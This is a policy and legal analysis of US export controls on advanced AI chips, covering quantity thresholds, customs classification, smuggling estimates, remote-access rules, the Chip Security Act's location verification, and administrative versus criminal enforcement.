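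Workstations are a more serious problem because the exclusion applies to products that contain a covered chip, as well as to the chip alone. A desktop machine isn't designed for a data centre, even if its processor is an H200, and Nvidia already sells a deskside computer built around one of its data-centre chips. On a literal reading, a dealer could export such machines to China without breaking the Act, and the buyer could take the processors out. Drafters can close this gap by denying the exclusion to any product containing a chip that would be covered on its own.

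The words "designed or marketed for use" have a history in drug law. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to have a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a record shop called The Flipside sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It held that "designed" refers to the physical features the manufacturer gave the item, so an ordinary pipe is not designed for drug use just because a customer might use it that way. "Marketed" refers to the retailer's conduct and requires intent, since a shop can hardly market an item for a use it does not intend. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States*, the Court confirmed that "designed for use" is also an objective test in the federal criminal law on drug equipment.

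These definitions leave hard cases among graphics cards. Nvidia uses the same die in the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, which it sells for data centres. The RTX 4090 has less memory and a cooler too bulky for most servers, and Nvidia's software licence for gaming cards forbids most data-centre use. These facts are good evidence that Nvidia did not design or market the card for data centres. But if a reseller puts eight of them in a rack-mounted server and advertises it for AI data centres, the reseller has designed and marketed a new product, which the exclusion does not cover.

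A second reseller could sell the same server without mentioning data centres. McFadden's "not for human consumption" labels did not stop a jury from convicting him, and a "gaming" label on a rack-mounted server with eight cards should carry no more weight. A drafter can reduce the temptation to mislabel by adding a quantity limit to the exclusion. Ten thousand RTX 4090s have the same total TPP as about 3,350 H200s, and an order that large is unlikely to be for gaming. Slow links between the 4090s would, however, make them a much worse cluster than the H200s.

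### Drug weights, packaging and the jury

The maximum sentence under ECRA is twenty years whether the defendant shipped one chip or ten thousand. Federal drug law sets higher minimum and maximum sentences as the weight rises:

| Drug | 5 to 40 years | 10 years to life |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin, total mixture | 100 g | 1 kg |
| LSD, total mixture | 1 g | 10 g |
| Methamphetamine, pure | 5 g | 50 g |
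| Methamphetamine, total mixture | 50 g | 500 g |

(These are the ranges for a first offence in which nobody died or suffered serious injury.)

In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that the weight of LSD used to set a mandatory minimum sentence includes the blotter paper carrying it. Richard Chapman and two others had sold 1,000 doses on blotter paper. The drug weighed about 50 milligrams, far below the one-gram threshold for a mandatory minimum, but the paper brought the total to 5.7 grams. The Court counted the paper because Congress had written "mixture or substance" and the LSD had soaked into it. A bottle or a car would not count, since the drug can easily be separated from it. The same 1,000 doses as pure crystal would have carried no mandatory minimum. In 1993 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, changed them to assume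 0.4 milligrams a dose. The Supreme Court ruled in *Neal v. United States* (1996) that this did not affect the statute, so judges have had to use one method for the guidelines and another for the statutory minimum.

A chip law that counts "servers" or "shipments" would repeat the mistake, because a server may hold two accelerators or eight. Adding up TPP avoids most of this problem. But BIS's method for licence applications, as CustomsMobile gives it, counts every chip in an item. Eight H200s in a server have 126,656 TPP, and the server's ordinary processors, which now have some AI functions, might add a few per cent. The addition makes no difference on an application form, but a criminal statute should count only chips that meet the control threshold by themselves.

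A quantity tier also changes who decides the facts. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the defendant had fired shots into a Black family's home and pleaded guilty to an offence with a ten-year maximum. The judge found a racial motive and gave him twelve years. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum sentence, except a previous conviction. *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) extended the rule to facts that raise the minimum. The jury there had found only that a gun was used or carried in a robbery, but the judge found that a robber had brandished it, which raised the minimum from five years to seven.

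Under current chip law, a judge can consider the number of chips when sentencing within the twenty-year maximum, without a jury finding. If Congress made the maximum depend on quantity, the prosecutor would have to prove the quantity to a jury. In a drug case, police usually still have the drugs and can weigh them, but a chip prosecutor may have only invoices and shipping records because the chips are in China.

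### The cigarette threshold

Cigarettes are a closer comparison to AI chips than drugs are, since they are legal to own and become contraband when tax on them is unpaid. The Contraband Cigarette Trafficking Act of 1978 makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly ship, sell or possess more than 10,000 cigarettes without the stamp showing that state tax was paid. That limit is 50 cartons, more than a year's supply for someone who smokes a pack a day. Manufacturers, licensed distributors and carriers with proper papers are exempt.

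The threshold keeps ordinary smokers out of federal court and leaves smaller cases to the states. Its level also affects how much smugglers carry at once. Until 2006 it was 60,000 cigarettes, so a driver could carry 300 cartons without committing this federal offence. At recent tax rates, selling a pack from Virginia in New York City avoids roughly $6 in tax, or about $18,000 for a load just under the old limit and $3,000 for one just under the new limit. Congress didn't say over what period to add up several smaller loads.

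The price of chips suggests a very low threshold or none. One H200 sells for around $30,000, so even a limit of ten chips would leave shipments worth $300,000 outside the criminal law. The useful parts of the cigarette law are its exemptions and its tax stamp. A police officer who stops a van full of cigarettes can see at once whether they are stamped, but chips have no equivalent mark, so a lawfully exported H200 looks the same as a smuggled one.

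### Counting in total TPP

BIS has already tried to count AI chips by their combined computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security built the AI Diffusion Rule around allowances in total TPP for most countries outside a group of close allies and the countries under arms embargo:

| Allowance | Total TPP | In H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a calendar year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
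| An approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| An approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |

BIS estimated the cluster size needed to train the largest models and set the allowance for approved operators about a year behind that estimate. It published the increases in advance, so the limits grew with the industry.

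The allowance of 26.9 million TPP covered what one buyer received from all its suppliers, and a supplier cannot know what its competitors have shipped. BIS therefore required the buyer to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, and to report when it reached the limit. It also barred sales through distributors. Under the country allowances, chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting, so somebody would have had to track them. None of this received a real test, because BIS shelved the rule before companies had to comply.

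Other limits were percentages. In text still in the regulations in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed an approved company from an allied country to place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. A percentage doesn't go out of date as chips improve, but it would make a poor element of a crime, because only the company knows its total, and a lawful installation could become unlawful when the company closed a data centre elsewhere.

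### Drafting a tier

A simple quantity tier for chips might read:

> Anyone who wilfully exports, reexports or transfers covered chips without a required licence may receive up to 10 years in prison. The maximum is 20 years if the chips in one scheme over any 12 months have a total TPP of 1,600,000 or more.

Twelve servers with eight H200s each have a total of 1,519,872 TPP, and thirteen have 1,646,528. The line therefore separates someone who diverts a few machines from someone who runs a business. The words about one scheme matter because without them a seller could send twelve servers every month, or 18.2 million TPP a year, and stay in the lower tier every time.

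Under the clause, the maximum sentence can still depend on which Nvidia datasheet the jury believes. A load of 100 H100s has a total TPP of 1,583,200 according to one datasheet and exactly 1,600,000 according to another, and the difference changes the maximum by ten years. An official TPP for each model would remove the ambiguity if the statute used the figure in force on the date of shipment.

TPP also undervalues some cargoes. Six hundred H20s have a total TPP of about 1.42 million and stay in the lower tier, but together they have about five times the memory bandwidth of the 102 H200s that would reach the upper one. Methamphetamine law has a similar problem and uses two alternative measures, the weight of the pure drug and the total weight of the mixture. A chip law could do the same with TPP and memory bandwidth.

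A fixed threshold would also become easier to reach as chips improve. Forty of Nvidia's B200s, or five servers, already reach the threshold of 1.6 million TPP, and one rack of 72 such chips exceeds it. Within a few years nearly every case would be in the upper tier, unless Congress let BIS raise the figure.

The tier also depends on the quantity shipped, not on the person's role. A warehouse worker who knowingly loads thirteen servers faces a higher maximum than the organiser who sells twelve. Critics have made the same point about drug sentencing for decades, because couriers often carry more than their bosses handle. This is a good reason to let quantity raise only the maximum sentence and never set a minimum, so that the judge can still give the worker a short sentence. The drafter should also specify whether the defendant must have known the total. Federal appeals courts have mostly held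 that a drug dealer need not know the weight, but a court might well read "wilfully" in an export statute to apply to everything that follows it, including the quantity.

### Where the comparison fails

In *McFadden*, the Supreme Court could let prosecutors rely on what the seller knew about the substance because anyone who handles heroin knows that the law probably forbids it. Most people who own an H200, by contrast, have done nothing wrong. A dealer can learn little from the chip's features about whether a sale is legal, because that depends on the buyer and the destination. Applying the drug-law rule on knowledge to chips would therefore expose ordinary dealers to prosecution for sales that nobody had warned them were illegal.

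Near-copies of chips also come from a few large companies that BIS can contact directly. Congress needed a catch-all for drugs because anonymous laboratories were inventing them faster than officials could list them. Designing and making an AI chip takes years and a very expensive factory, and the maker announces the chip publicly. BIS restricted the H20 by sending Nvidia a letter. A vague similarity clause adds little to that power, provided BIS also publishes the restriction quickly for resellers. The case for the clause is stronger if Congress doesn't trust BIS to act. BIS took more than a year to restrict the H20, but that was because it was slow to decide, and the same officials would have to enforce the clause.

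Harm also adds up differently for chips than for drugs. Each gram of heroin injures someone, so the dealer's total is a fair measure of the damage. For chips, the total that matters is the buyer's, because eight in a Shenzhen office matter very little, while 10,000 in one data centre can train a large model, even if forty sellers each supplied 250 of them. BIS recognised this in its limit on remote access, which applies to the data centre's operator. A seller can fairly be held responsible for the buyer's total only if he knew about it.

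Quantities of chips are easier to prove than quantities of drugs or cigarettes, because the maker gives each board a serial number and records who first bought it. With a list of those numbers, a prosecutor can prove how many chips a seller had, and of which model, without having the goods in court. Chips can be traced beyond the first sale only if someone records later transfers too.

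## Following the hardware after it is sold

When AI servers arrive in Malaysia, the importer tells customs what they are, what they cost and where they came from. Nobody has to state the chips' total processing performance (TPP), either at import or when the servers are resold. A lawyer with the datasheet can apply the definition in 3A090 exactly, but a customs officer usually can't, and after two or three resales even the seller may not know what the definition covers.

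### What customs forms record

Almost every trading country classifies goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. A server with eight H200s usually goes under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units. A loose accelerator board usually goes under 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories, and a bare packaged chip under 8542.31, for processors and controllers. None of these codes depends on speed or memory bandwidth. An ordinary business server with no accelerator also goes under 8471.50, and 8473.30 also covers office computer motherboards and empty computer cases.

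American exporters give their own government more information. Their electronic export filing includes the control number when the goods need a licence. But the exporter chooses that number, and it doesn't travel with the goods. The importer files a new declaration with a tariff code, and so does anyone who later re-exports the server.

To find out whether a crate holds controlled chips, an officer has to open the servers, read the model names on the boards and look up the figures. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS avoids this problem for licensed sales to China by requiring a laboratory review of every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Foreign ports have no such laboratory, but officers there can look for odd prices instead. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs around $300,000, or $2,300 a kilogram. That is several times the price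 per kilogram of an ordinary server, so a heavy machine with a very low declared value is worth inspecting.

Trade statistics for Malaysia's exports to China under tariff code 8473.30 combine motherboards, memory modules and accelerators in one total, so they do not show how many accelerators were shipped. Company accounts can also mislead. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent, because many buyers use Singapore offices to handle invoices.

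Governments can write chip performance into customs codes. President Trump's 25 per cent tariff of January 2026 applies to a special heading that singles out goods within the ordinary computer codes by their TPP and DRAM bandwidth, in ranges that fit the H200 and the MI325X. Other countries could do something similar, because each may add its own digits after the six that all countries share. If Malaysia, Singapore and the United States all split 8471.50 and 8473.30 at the limits in 3A090, their officials could compare what one country sent with what another received. Importers would then have to know the TPP of what they were buying, which would be a burden for a shop that imports gaming cards but little trouble for a company buying $300,000 servers.

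### Used and repaired boards

Documentation becomes less complete as the hardware gets older. A maker knows the export control number of each product, but the number isn't on the board, and a second-hand dealer may have only a model name and a price. An American data centre can legally sell its old H100s to a dealer in the next state without asking where they will end up. The law treats a four-year-old H100 the same as a new one because its theoretical peak performance is the same.

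Repairs also make the maker's original sales records less accurate every year, even if everyone is honest, because data centres regularly return failed boards and receive replacements with different serial numbers.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's advanced chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. Repair volumes are indirect evidence of how many of these chips are in use. At 500 a month, the firm would repair 6,000 chips a year. If 5 to 10 per cent of chips need repair each year, its customers would have between 60,000 and 120,000 in use. The true number could be much lower, because 500 was the firm's upper figure and some of the chips were A100s that entered China legally before October 2022.

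A broken board also raises the question of whether it is still controlled. It performs no operations, but its datasheet peak is unchanged, and a repairer might build six working boards out of ten dead ones. BIS's formula uses the theoretical maximum, which suggests that dead boards are still controlled, though a defendant could argue that a dead chip has no maximum. Adopting the gun-law wording about weapons that someone can "readily restore" would settle this.

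### How many chips reached China

The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China covers 2024. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled that year, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. Their report came out before the largest cases became public, so it is of little use for estimating smuggling in 2025 or 2026.

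Other figures cover only part of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit that traces illicit networks through trade records. For 2022 to 2025, C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes, and it linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the office of Senator Mike Rounds on reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. The Super Micro allegations concern $2.5 billion worth of machines.

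The table converts these sums into chips at $40,000 each, a rough price for one accelerator with its share of the server.

| What the figure covers | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS traced, 2022 to 2025 | $13.4 million | 335, or more if many were older or cheaper models |
| Eight networks cited by Rounds's office | over $800 million | over 20,000 |
| Machines in the Super Micro allegations | $2.5 billion | 62,500 |
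| Purchases linked to Megaspeed, lawful or not | $4.6 billion | 115,000 |
| All smuggling in 2024, Grunewald and Fist | not given | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count. The Megaspeed row gives total purchases, not smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips.

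The gap between $13.4 million and the billions in the other rows comes mainly from the standard of proof. C4ADS counted shipments it could identify in records, and most of the rest can't be identified from their tariff codes. Prosecutors' totals are larger because they can get emails and bank records that a non-profit can't, but those totals cover only the networks they happened to investigate.

Nvidia has been the most sceptical about the scale of smuggling. In October 2026 it told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion uncovered by officials and the press was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips doesn't support this. If they were all H100s, smuggling would have supplied nearly as much computing power in a year as China's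 leading chipmaker, Huawei. The smuggled chips would have a combined TPP of about 2.2 billion, compared with about 2.4 billion for the 200,000 chips that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave as Huawei's maximum output for 2025. Nvidia's description would be fair at the bottom of the range, 10,000 chips. Huang has since partly changed his position, telling senators on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported.

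All of these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies bought but kept abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* repeats a claim from the *South China Morning Post* that such subsidiaries, in Malaysia and elsewhere, acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The buyers considered this legal, but under BIS's guidance of May 2026 the sales had always needed a licence because of where the parent companies are headquartered. An estimate of unlicensed trade should include these chips if the law aims to keep chips away from Chinese companies, but not if it aims only to keep them out of China, though a firm can train a model on chips abroad much as it can on chips at home.

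### Renting the computing power

A Chinese company can train an AI model without owning any chips or moving hardware across a border. It can rent time on servers in Johor or Frankfurt, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model.

The export rules regulate the movement of items, so for most of their history they didn't cover the sale of computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009 that such sales fall outside the rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this guidance widely cited, and cloud companies built their compliance programmes on it. The provider's own purchase of the chips was an export, but a Malaysian or German provider with no Chinese parent generally needed no licence for them.

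BIS tried to discourage the practice before it had a rule against it. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement warning suppliers about cloud providers that train AI models for companies with headquarters in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS called this a red flag that the chips might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and said it could add a foreign company that did such training to the Entity List. The warning gave suppliers a reason to ask questions, but it didn't require a licence for ordinary commercial training.

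### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill to fill this gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not then consider cloud services to be exports. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so that BIS could require licences for it and penalise violations. BIS could also bar offenders from providing remote access, as it can already bar them from exporting.

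The bill contains no TPP limit. It defines remote access as a foreign person accessing an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The definition covers an item only once the Commerce Secretary has found that using it could be a serious danger to national security or foreign policy, and nothing is unlawful before then. It isn't limited to chips or to Chinese users, so BIS could use the same power against, say, a Russian company that runs controlled design software on a server in Dubai.

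The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". If negligence were enough for criminal liability, a cloud company could commit a crime by failing to check who its customer was. The drafters therefore added that the definition does not lower the mental state needed for criminal liability, which remains wilfulness. A careless provider risks an administrative penalty, but prison is possible only for wilful violations.

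But the definition awkwardly applies the words about negligence to how the foreign person gets access, and a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a rented server nearly always does so on purpose. It is the provider's care that matters. A clearer text would define remote access without any mental state and apply those words to whoever provides it.

The Senate has not passed the bill. Eastland reports that the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act heading for the defence bill includes its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, which Senator Dave McCormick supports.

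### The rule of November 2026

BIS did not wait for Congress. Under its new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to provide AI chips, or machines containing them, to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from the restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these as Macau and 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could have received without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

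Suppose an operator in Johor owns 2,000 H200s and rents them to Malaysian and American customers. In March 2027 it agrees to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Those 800 chips have a total TPP of 12.67 million, so the operator needs a licence before the service starts. It would not need one for 750 chips, which have a total TPP of 11.87 million. BIS's older rule on shipments "for an entity" wouldn't apply either, because 750 is well under half of the data centre's chips.

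The operator needs the licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Operators must also count the chips across "linked data centers", separate sites that share work as a single pool, so an operator that split the 800 chips between two connected buildings would still need a licence.

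Summaries of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each company's access or to the total. The National Law Review and Katten refer to access provided to "a company" from the restricted countries, while WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that such "companies" receive. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H200s from the same data centre, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 63 million. The operator is under the threshold if access is counted per company, but at five times the threshold if it is added up. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and it would be useful to ask it to settle this.

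The threshold measures capacity, and the National Law Review mentions no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 800 H200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it and gets about 160 times as much computing. A limit on total operations over twelve months would track the risk better, but the operator would have to keep usage records for each customer, and a supplier could not know when it shipped the chips whether a customer would exceed the limit.

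According to Holland & Knight, suppliers must be able to produce information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the centre won't or can't provide this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. That presumption helps BIS in an administrative case, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the supplier acted wilfully. The inquiry extends beyond the immediate customer, so it also covers a Singapore company that trains models for a Chinese firm or provides models to one. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's approval.

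The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the supplier files a report. Katten warns that the preamble contradicts this exemption by letting operators serving such systems continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies whatever the chips are for. Holland & Knight describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, unless BIS has approved every company involved in advance. Sellers who need no licence in the five countries because the buyer's group is American must file a monthly report giving the control number, product name, TPP, quantity and every known end user. Customs declarations lack this information, but BIS collects it only for the sales it considers least risky.

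The data-centre control is weakest in its legal basis. The Johor operator's new contract arguably fits ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, since the chips now have a different use. An operator that has served Shenzhen customers since 2024 and continues to do so makes no such change, but BIS still requires it to get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition that licence would lift. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because officials thought they needed new powers.

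A defendant would quote the 2009 advice and the 2026 bill to argue that renting out computers was lawful. This argument would be strong in a prosecution for anything done before 19 November 2026 and weaker afterwards, when the published regulation gives clear notice. The question of whether BIS had the power to write that regulation would remain, and Congress could settle it by enacting either remote-access bill.

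### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines covered products by control number, as the AI OVERWATCH Act partly does, and would require each exported product to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 counts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as such a mechanism. Companies might also meet the requirement with sworn statements or chips that report their location, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

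Location reporting works by timing. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A faster reply can therefore rule Shenzhen out, but a slower one proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

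The deadlines in the bill have lengthened since 2025. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, compared versions of the bill and quotes the March 2026 text, so readers can check the dates (Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The last column assumes that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
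|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported products | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Order requiring stronger mechanisms | mandatory | optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) received an amendment that kept the one-year deadline for the basic mechanism. Eastland reports that the bill is among those cleared for the defence package.

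Rehman's main objection is to the word "periodic". Inspections on a fixed schedule give the operator time to prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. If Commerce chose periodic audits as the only mechanism, companies could comply with the Act and learn little. Adding "unannounced" to the audit clause would be a simple change to the text, but inspectors would need permission from the country where the data centre is. She also criticises the bill for letting Commerce choose whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Without that record, the checks would show where a chip is but not whether it should be there.

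The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 on the grounds that the technology was new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in private technical talks that they could make it work, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The objection is stronger for machines that never connect to the internet, as in some secure facilities, and an on-site audit makes sense for those.

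Cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates what bills would cost, expected the government to spend about $12 million over roughly five years. It expected the cost to companies to stay below the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive, a little over $200 million a year. If companies exported two million covered chips in a year, $200 million would be $100 a chip, about a third of one per cent of an H200's price. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that location signals were also the cheapest option.

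The requirement would apply to products exported, reexported or transferred after it takes effect. It would not cover chips already installed abroad until they moved, so it would do little about the hardware that reached China in 2024. It also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they could operate.

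### Nvidia's own location requirement

Nvidia has begun doing part of this by contract. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips and that can also estimate where the chips are. Nvidia required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States.

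According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and Nvidia will use it to verify their identity and location when BIS inspects a site. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses. Refusing would breach the contract, but it would not be an export offence unless the customer had also moved the chips.

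A company that buys servers to resell them isn't a neocloud and never has to install anything. C4ADS found that smugglers had bought through research initiatives and shell companies, and Nvidia's new requirement wouldn't cover either.

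## Choosing administrative or criminal enforcement

A cloud company in Johor that moves its Nvidia servers to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US export law. BIS can bring an administrative case and impose a fine or a ban on exporting. The Justice Department can prosecute, and people may go to prison. ECRA uses the same list of unlawful acts for both, so one shipment can lead to either kind of case or to both at once. The Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that the government may prosecute someone for conduct that has already led to a civil penalty.

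### The two tracks side by side

| | Administrative case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS | The Justice Department, usually after a grand jury indictment |
| Who decides | An administrative law judge recommends a result, and the head of BIS decides | A jury decides guilt, and a judge sets the sentence |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Mental state | None for most violations | Wilfulness |
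| Maximum for each violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | 20 years for an individual, and a fine of $1 million or twice the gain |
| Time limit | Five years | Five years, plus up to three while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad |
| Extra measures | Loss of licences, ban on exporting | Forfeiture, and a ban on exporting for up to 10 years |

The U.S. Code still gives the flat civil maximum as $300,000. The current figure is in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It has not risen since 2025, because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data, and Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the old amounts. The flat figure matters only for sales worth less than about $187,000, because the maximum for larger sales is twice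 their value. For one $300,000 server, the maximum is $600,000.

BIS usually opens an administrative case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and invites a settlement. Most companies settle. A company that refuses gets a hearing, but the head of BIS makes the final decision. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. An exporter who made the same argument against BIS would probably lose, because the Court left an exception for subjects, such as foreign commerce, that Congress has long allowed officials to decide.

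The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, which is short when the chips have passed through several countries. In 2024 Congress doubled the limit for sanctions offences to ten years but left ECRA's unchanged.

BIS can also act against a company without proving any violation. It can issue a temporary denial order, lasting up to 180 days at first, to prevent an imminent breach. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to the Federal Register (2024), the committee needs a majority to add a company but must be unanimous to remove one.

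The twenty-year maximum is a poor guide to the likely sentence. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, a first offender convicted at trial of evading "national security controls" faces a range of roughly five to six and a half years. For other export offences, the range starts at 15 months. Entry 3A090 controls chips mainly for regional stability, not national security, so a chip smuggler can argue for the lower range. A judge would probably consider the military purpose that BIS has given for the rules since 2022, but BIS could settle the question by adding national security to the entry's reasons for control.

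### What a seller has to know

To convict someone of "willfully" dealing in guns without a federal licence, the government must prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which law he was breaking. The Supreme Court decided this by six votes to three in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan, who had no licence, used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, and sold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. He argued that nobody had proved he knew about the licensing rule, but the Court upheld his conviction.

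In *Bryan*, the Supreme Court distinguished two earlier cases, on tax and on the reporting of cash transactions, in which it had required proof that the defendant knew the specific duty. It had done so because such technical rules could trap people doing something that looked innocent. Exporters have argued that their rules are just as technical, but appeals courts have mostly disagreed. The Ninth Circuit applied *Bryan* to sanctions on Iran in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010). In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Tennessee professor who had shared military drone research with foreign students, and held that he did not have to know the data was on the government's list of controlled arms. The Fourth Circuit reached the same conclusion in an ammunition case, *United States v. Bishop* (2014). ECRA also uses the word "willfully", and courts will probably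 read it the same way.

A chip seller therefore has to know enough about the goods and the buyer to realise that the sale is illegal, but doesn't have to know the chip's TPP or control number.

| What the seller knew | Is the export wilful? |
|---|---|
| The goods are H200s for a laboratory in Shenzhen, and the US forbids such sales without permission. He has never heard of TPP or 3A090. | Yes |
| The TPP is 15,832, but he sincerely believes that a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary needs no licence. | No |
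| The supplier called the boards gaming cards, and he believed it. | No |
| He understated the price to save the buyer import tax, and knew nothing about export controls. | Probably not |

All four sellers can still face an administrative penalty if the export needed a licence. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could impose export penalties without proof of knowledge.

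The last row is the hardest case. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Bryan*, asked which law a defendant had to know he was breaking if it need not be the one in the charge. A version of this question arose in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), where a man tried to send rifle scopes to Indonesia. He apparently believed that an arms embargo forbade it, but the United States had already lifted the embargo. The Seventh Circuit reversed his conviction because nothing showed he knew that the scopes required a licence. A lie told to avoid Malaysian tax is similarly weak proof that a seller knew of an American export rule, although a jury may well hold it against him.

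A seller who calculated a TPP of 4,700, kept the worksheet and shipped the chip has good evidence of an honest belief that it fell below the 4,800 threshold, even if an expert later calculates 4,850. If the worksheet had shown 4,850, it would be very strong evidence that the seller knew the chip was over the threshold.

ECRA is unclear about the intent required to convict someone who helps with a violation. It punishes anyone who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, "or aids and abets" one, but does not repeat "willfully" before the last phrase. A prosecutor could argue that convicting a freight agent requires a lower level of intent than convicting the smuggler he helps. That argument probably fails, because the Supreme Court has required proof that an accomplice intended to assist the crime, but adding "willfully" before "aids and abets" would settle the question.

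### Red flags and the smuggling statute

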